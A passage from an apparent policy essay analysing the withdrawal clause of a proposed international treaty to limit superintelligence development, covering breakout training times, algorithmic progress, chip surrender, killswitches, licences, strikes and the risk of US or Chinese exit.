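| 10,000 | 290 days | 380 days | 410 days | 470 days | 655 days |
| 1,000 | 7.9 years | 8.2 years | 8.3 years | 8.4 years | 8.9 years |
| 16 | About 500 years | About 500 years | About 500 years | About 500 years | About 500 years |

A longer notice period adds the same number of days however many chips the state owns, while training time is inversely proportional to the number of chips. Extending notice from three months to twelve delays the finished model by about 275 days. Cutting the state's chips from 100,000 to 10,000 delays it nearly as much, by about 260 days. A further cut to 1,000 adds about seven years, which no plausible notice period could match.

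One advantage of a longer notice period is that inspectors are still in the country while it runs, but the state can use the same months to prepare. Finke raises this problem for fixed-term treaties, where developers who expect the limits to end could spend the last months getting ready. A state with 100,000 chips that has had a year to prepare still needs only 29 days after it leaves. A twelve-month notice period is therefore most useful if inspectors spend it removing the chips.

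These times could easily be wrong by a factor of two or three. Scher and colleagues assume less precise arithmetic and better use of each chip, which makes an H100 about two and a half times as fast and would cut the 29 days to about 12. The work could also take longer, because developers normally run many experiments before the final training run and large clusters break down.

The state might also improve an existing model instead of training a new one. The draft would limit such further training to 10²³ operations, which a thousand chips would reach in about three days. Sixteen chips, the most the draft would leave unmonitored in one cluster, would take about six months, if the model fitted into their memory.

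### Better algorithms shorten the training times

Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computing. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., December 2025) estimates the improvement at about sixfold a year. If that continued, a model that needs 10²⁶ operations to train today would need about 1.7 × 10²⁵ after one year and 4.6 × 10²³ after three. Sixteen chips would need 500 years to train the model today, but a little over two years after three years of such improvement. Scher and colleagues relied on an older estimate of threefold a year, which would reduce the 500 years to about 18 over the same period.

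Progress on this scale would also make a long notice period less valuable. A state with 10,000 chips would need about 186 days for its training run if it left after three months' notice, but only 48 days if it left after twelve. The nine extra months of notice would delay the finished model by about four and a half months.

Scher and colleagues would therefore ban research into more efficient training as well as large training runs. The ban should slow progress among members, though inspectors would have much more trouble detecting a few researchers with ordinary computers than a data centre. Progress can also jump well ahead of its average rate. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that a single invention, the transformer design behind today's language models, cut the operations needed by a factor of about seven. A state that kept such a discovery secret could leave the treaty with a much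 shorter breakout time than other governments expected.

Kaplan's disclosure is a problem for any treaty that relies on counting operations. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that much of the recent improvement had come from algorithms and that a threshold of 10²⁶ could miss some capable models, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Since June the company has recommended 10²⁵ as the regulatory threshold for large developers. At 10²⁵ operations, every training time in the table would be a tenth as long, and 10,000 chips would need 29 days.

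backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, called the disclosure "really bad news" for agreements that depend on monitoring chips. A reply pointed out that Anthropic was describing most of its models, so the largest may have used more. That is a fair correction. But a treaty has to restrain a departing state that copies the most efficient developer, and some of the efficient models were also at the frontier.

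Another reason to remove chips is that doing so would slow research. Tadepalli models software progress as proportional to research labour to the power of 0.55, multiplied by research computing to the power of 0.45. In this model, a state that lost nine-tenths of its research chips but kept all its researchers would progress at about 35 per cent of its former speed.

### Removing the chips under supervision

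If a departing state surrendered its chips as Scher and colleagues propose, it would move from the top row of the table to the bottom. The procedure looks workable for declared hardware. Members would register every large cluster, with serial numbers where available, and update the register at least every ninety days. Inspectors would certify the destruction of any chip.

The main objection is that a state which must surrender its chips after giving notice has a strong reason not to give notice. If it has 100,000 chips and obeys the rules, it spends a year dismantling its data centres and leaves with almost nothing. If it expels the inspectors instead, it could finish its training run in about a month. It could also remain a member and hide some of its chips. The NPT does not create this problem, because a member that gives proper notice can keep nearly everything it has built. Helfer defends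 exit clauses partly because they encourage governments to leave openly instead of cheating, and a duty to surrender chips weakens that incentive.

A sudden departure would still be risky. Inspectors would be at the data centres all the time, so other governments would probably learn of their expulsion at once and treat it as evidence of a breakout. Members could also make an orderly exit less painful by guaranteeing that a departing state could rent monitored chips in member countries over the internet, which the draft does not stop countries outside the treaty from doing. The state could then keep its AI services. This might satisfy a government that disliked the inspections or the cost, but not one that was leaving to train a prohibited model.

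### Controlling the chips in advance

Scher and colleagues left three stronger measures out of their draft: mutual killswitches, chip licences and hosting in third countries. Each has serious weaknesses.

A shut-off switch would be fast enough to interrupt even a 29-day training run. AI Futures Project's scenario includes a similar arrangement called "mutually assured compute destruction". But a government could also use a switch in a dispute unrelated to AI, such as one over Taiwan. In a crisis, each side might fear that the other would use a switch first, and by then hospitals, banks and armed forces could depend on the chips. The state that owned the building housing the chips would also have ample opportunity to tamper with the switch. Scher and colleagues think current chips probably have flaws that would let owners bypass monitoring, and cite an estimate that developing mechanisms able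 to withstand a capable government would take two to five years.

**Licences that lapse.** Licences have an advantage over a switch because the other members only have to stop renewing them, and nobody has to decide to attack. They would have to expire quickly, since a three-month licence would give a state with 100,000 chips time to finish its training run three times. But the locks go into new chips, so older ones would keep working until they wore out or someone refitted them. A state with its own factories could make chips without locks, and China already has the beginnings of a domestic supply chain. Members might also refuse renewal to win an unrelated dispute, which would give every country a reason to develop unlocked chips.

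**Hardware in third countries.** Most small countries hosting another member's chips would be too weak or too afraid to seize them, because a great power could threaten the host or take the chips back by force. A host might also leave the treaty while other countries' chips were on its territory. Governments would also hesitate to run military or intelligence work on machines that another state could inspect.

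### Threatening force, or allowing no exit

Article XII of the draft by Scher and colleagues permits strikes on AI hardware, and the other members would promise not to treat a proportionate strike as a provocation. The draft makes strikes easier by having members concentrate their chips in declared places. The threat of a strike might work against a weaker state, though the bombing of Iran also left inspectors not knowing where its uranium was. The threat is hard to believe when the target has nuclear weapons. The threat also gives any state that plans to leave a reason to disperse its chips and keep its plans secret.

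Manheim (2026), in *Agreement not to defect (alone) can mitigate loss of control risks*, argues that any AI treaty will be vulnerable because a country could gain so much by breaking it. He proposes a public agreement to punish defectors by more than they gain. But a country that built superintelligence might be too powerful to punish, so he proposes that the agreement also specify how a future superintelligence should remedy the defection that created it. This could work only if the superintelligence cared about the agreement, and the treaty's supporters want a treaty because they doubt that anyone can ensure this.

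A treaty could also omit the withdrawal clause. As Finke notes, the UN Charter has none. A departing state could then not argue that it was only exercising a treaty right, and other states could more easily justify sanctions. But the departing state would still have its chips, and a member that felt trapped might cheat, as Finke warns. A treaty without an exit might also stay in force after researchers had solved the problem it was meant to address, since ending it would require every member's consent.

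### If the United States or China left

These remedies are most plausible for countries that depend on others for chips or protection. The United States and China, whose exit would do the most damage, do not. Finke concludes that reputation would be the main thing holding a great power to the agreement, unless one could switch off the other's chips. He adds that a reputation for keeping promises is worth more if countries with advanced AI still gain from trading with countries without it. A government that expected superintelligence to make it self-sufficient or dominant would have less reason to protect its reputation.

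China may also object to the terms. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) argues that China will not accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place, and that the United States must be prepared to threaten "throttling" to get an agreement. If China joined because of such a threat, it would have a reason to leave once the threat no longer worked, for instance because Chinese factories could make what American suppliers had withheld.

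If the United States or China left the treaty, the other might follow. Suppose that China gave twelve months' notice and the United States gave its own the next day. Under the rules that Scher and colleagues propose, both would have to spend the year dismantling their chips, and if both complied, neither could race when the year ended. But each would have to trust that the other was complying. If the United States suspected China of keeping a hidden reserve, it would want to keep its own chips too, and China would reason the same way about the United States.

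Staying in the treaty would also be dangerous for the United States. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, half the notice period they propose. The United States could not quickly suspend its obligations by citing a breach, as it did with the INF Treaty, because a proper withdrawal by China would not be a violation. A government in this position would probably stop complying first and look for a legal argument afterwards.

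The treaty could technically continue after the United States or China left, but the other would be the only founding member on the Executive Council. Smaller countries would have agreed to a system that two rivals ran jointly, and some might not accept one that a single power controlled. But most of them could not quickly build frontier AI. Scher and colleagues think that even without global enforcement, a pause by the United States and China would probably hold for a couple of years before the next country caught up.

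A leading power might leave because it had changed its mind about the danger. For example, its scientists might announce a method for controlling superintelligence, and its government might believe them while other governments did not. Because the withdrawal clause is self-judging, that government's opinion would be enough to justify leaving. If the training limit rose in stages as members met agreed safety conditions, as Finke suggests, the government might instead stay and argue for a higher limit, although the others could still refuse.

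No one can estimate the risk of exit with much precision. *AI 2040* gave its own deal roughly a 48 per cent chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years, according to Friedman in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*. That figure is a judgement about an imagined treaty, but it comes from the people who designed the deal.

### Where the nuclear comparison fails

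The IAEA's accounting works because nobody can copy uranium. It would work for chips too, but not for trained models.

The amount of uranium-235 needed for a bomb also stays much the same from year to year, so the IAEA can keep using 25 kilograms as its measure. But the computing needed for a given level of AI keeps falling, so an AI treaty would have to keep lowering its limits to remain equally strict. Each reduction would give some member a new grievance and perhaps a reason to leave.

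The NPT mainly restrains countries without nuclear weapons, but a treaty on superintelligence would restrict the leading AI powers most, because they are closest to building it. They would therefore be the most tempted to leave, and other countries would be least able to stop them. The ABM and INF treaties are closer precedents than the NPT in this respect, because they restrained the strongest military powers and ended when one of those powers left.

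The NPT survived North Korea's bomb, but Scher and colleagues believe that a treaty on superintelligence could not survive anyone building it, because one such system might kill everybody. If they are right, a withdrawal clause could be fatal even if members used it as rarely as they have used Article X. But a government that shared this belief would also have less reason to leave, because it would expect superintelligence to destroy its own country too, whereas North Korea could expect a bomb to protect it. The treaty is in most danger from a government that thinks the risk is exaggerated, or that would rather take the risk itself than let a rival take it.

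Some differences make AI easier to control than nuclear weapons. Uranium-235 lasts for hundreds of millions of years, but AI chips need replacing after a few years, so a departing state that cannot make its own will see its stock decline. Chip production is also unusually concentrated. According to Scher and colleagues, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced logic chips, and the Dutch company ASML makes all the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines needed to produce them. Intelligence agencies can probably find a data centre with 10,000 chips, which is much harder to hide than a small centrifuge plant. These advantages would shrink if better algorithms let a few hundred chips do the same work, because Scher and colleagues are unsure whether anyone could reliably find even 1,000 chips.
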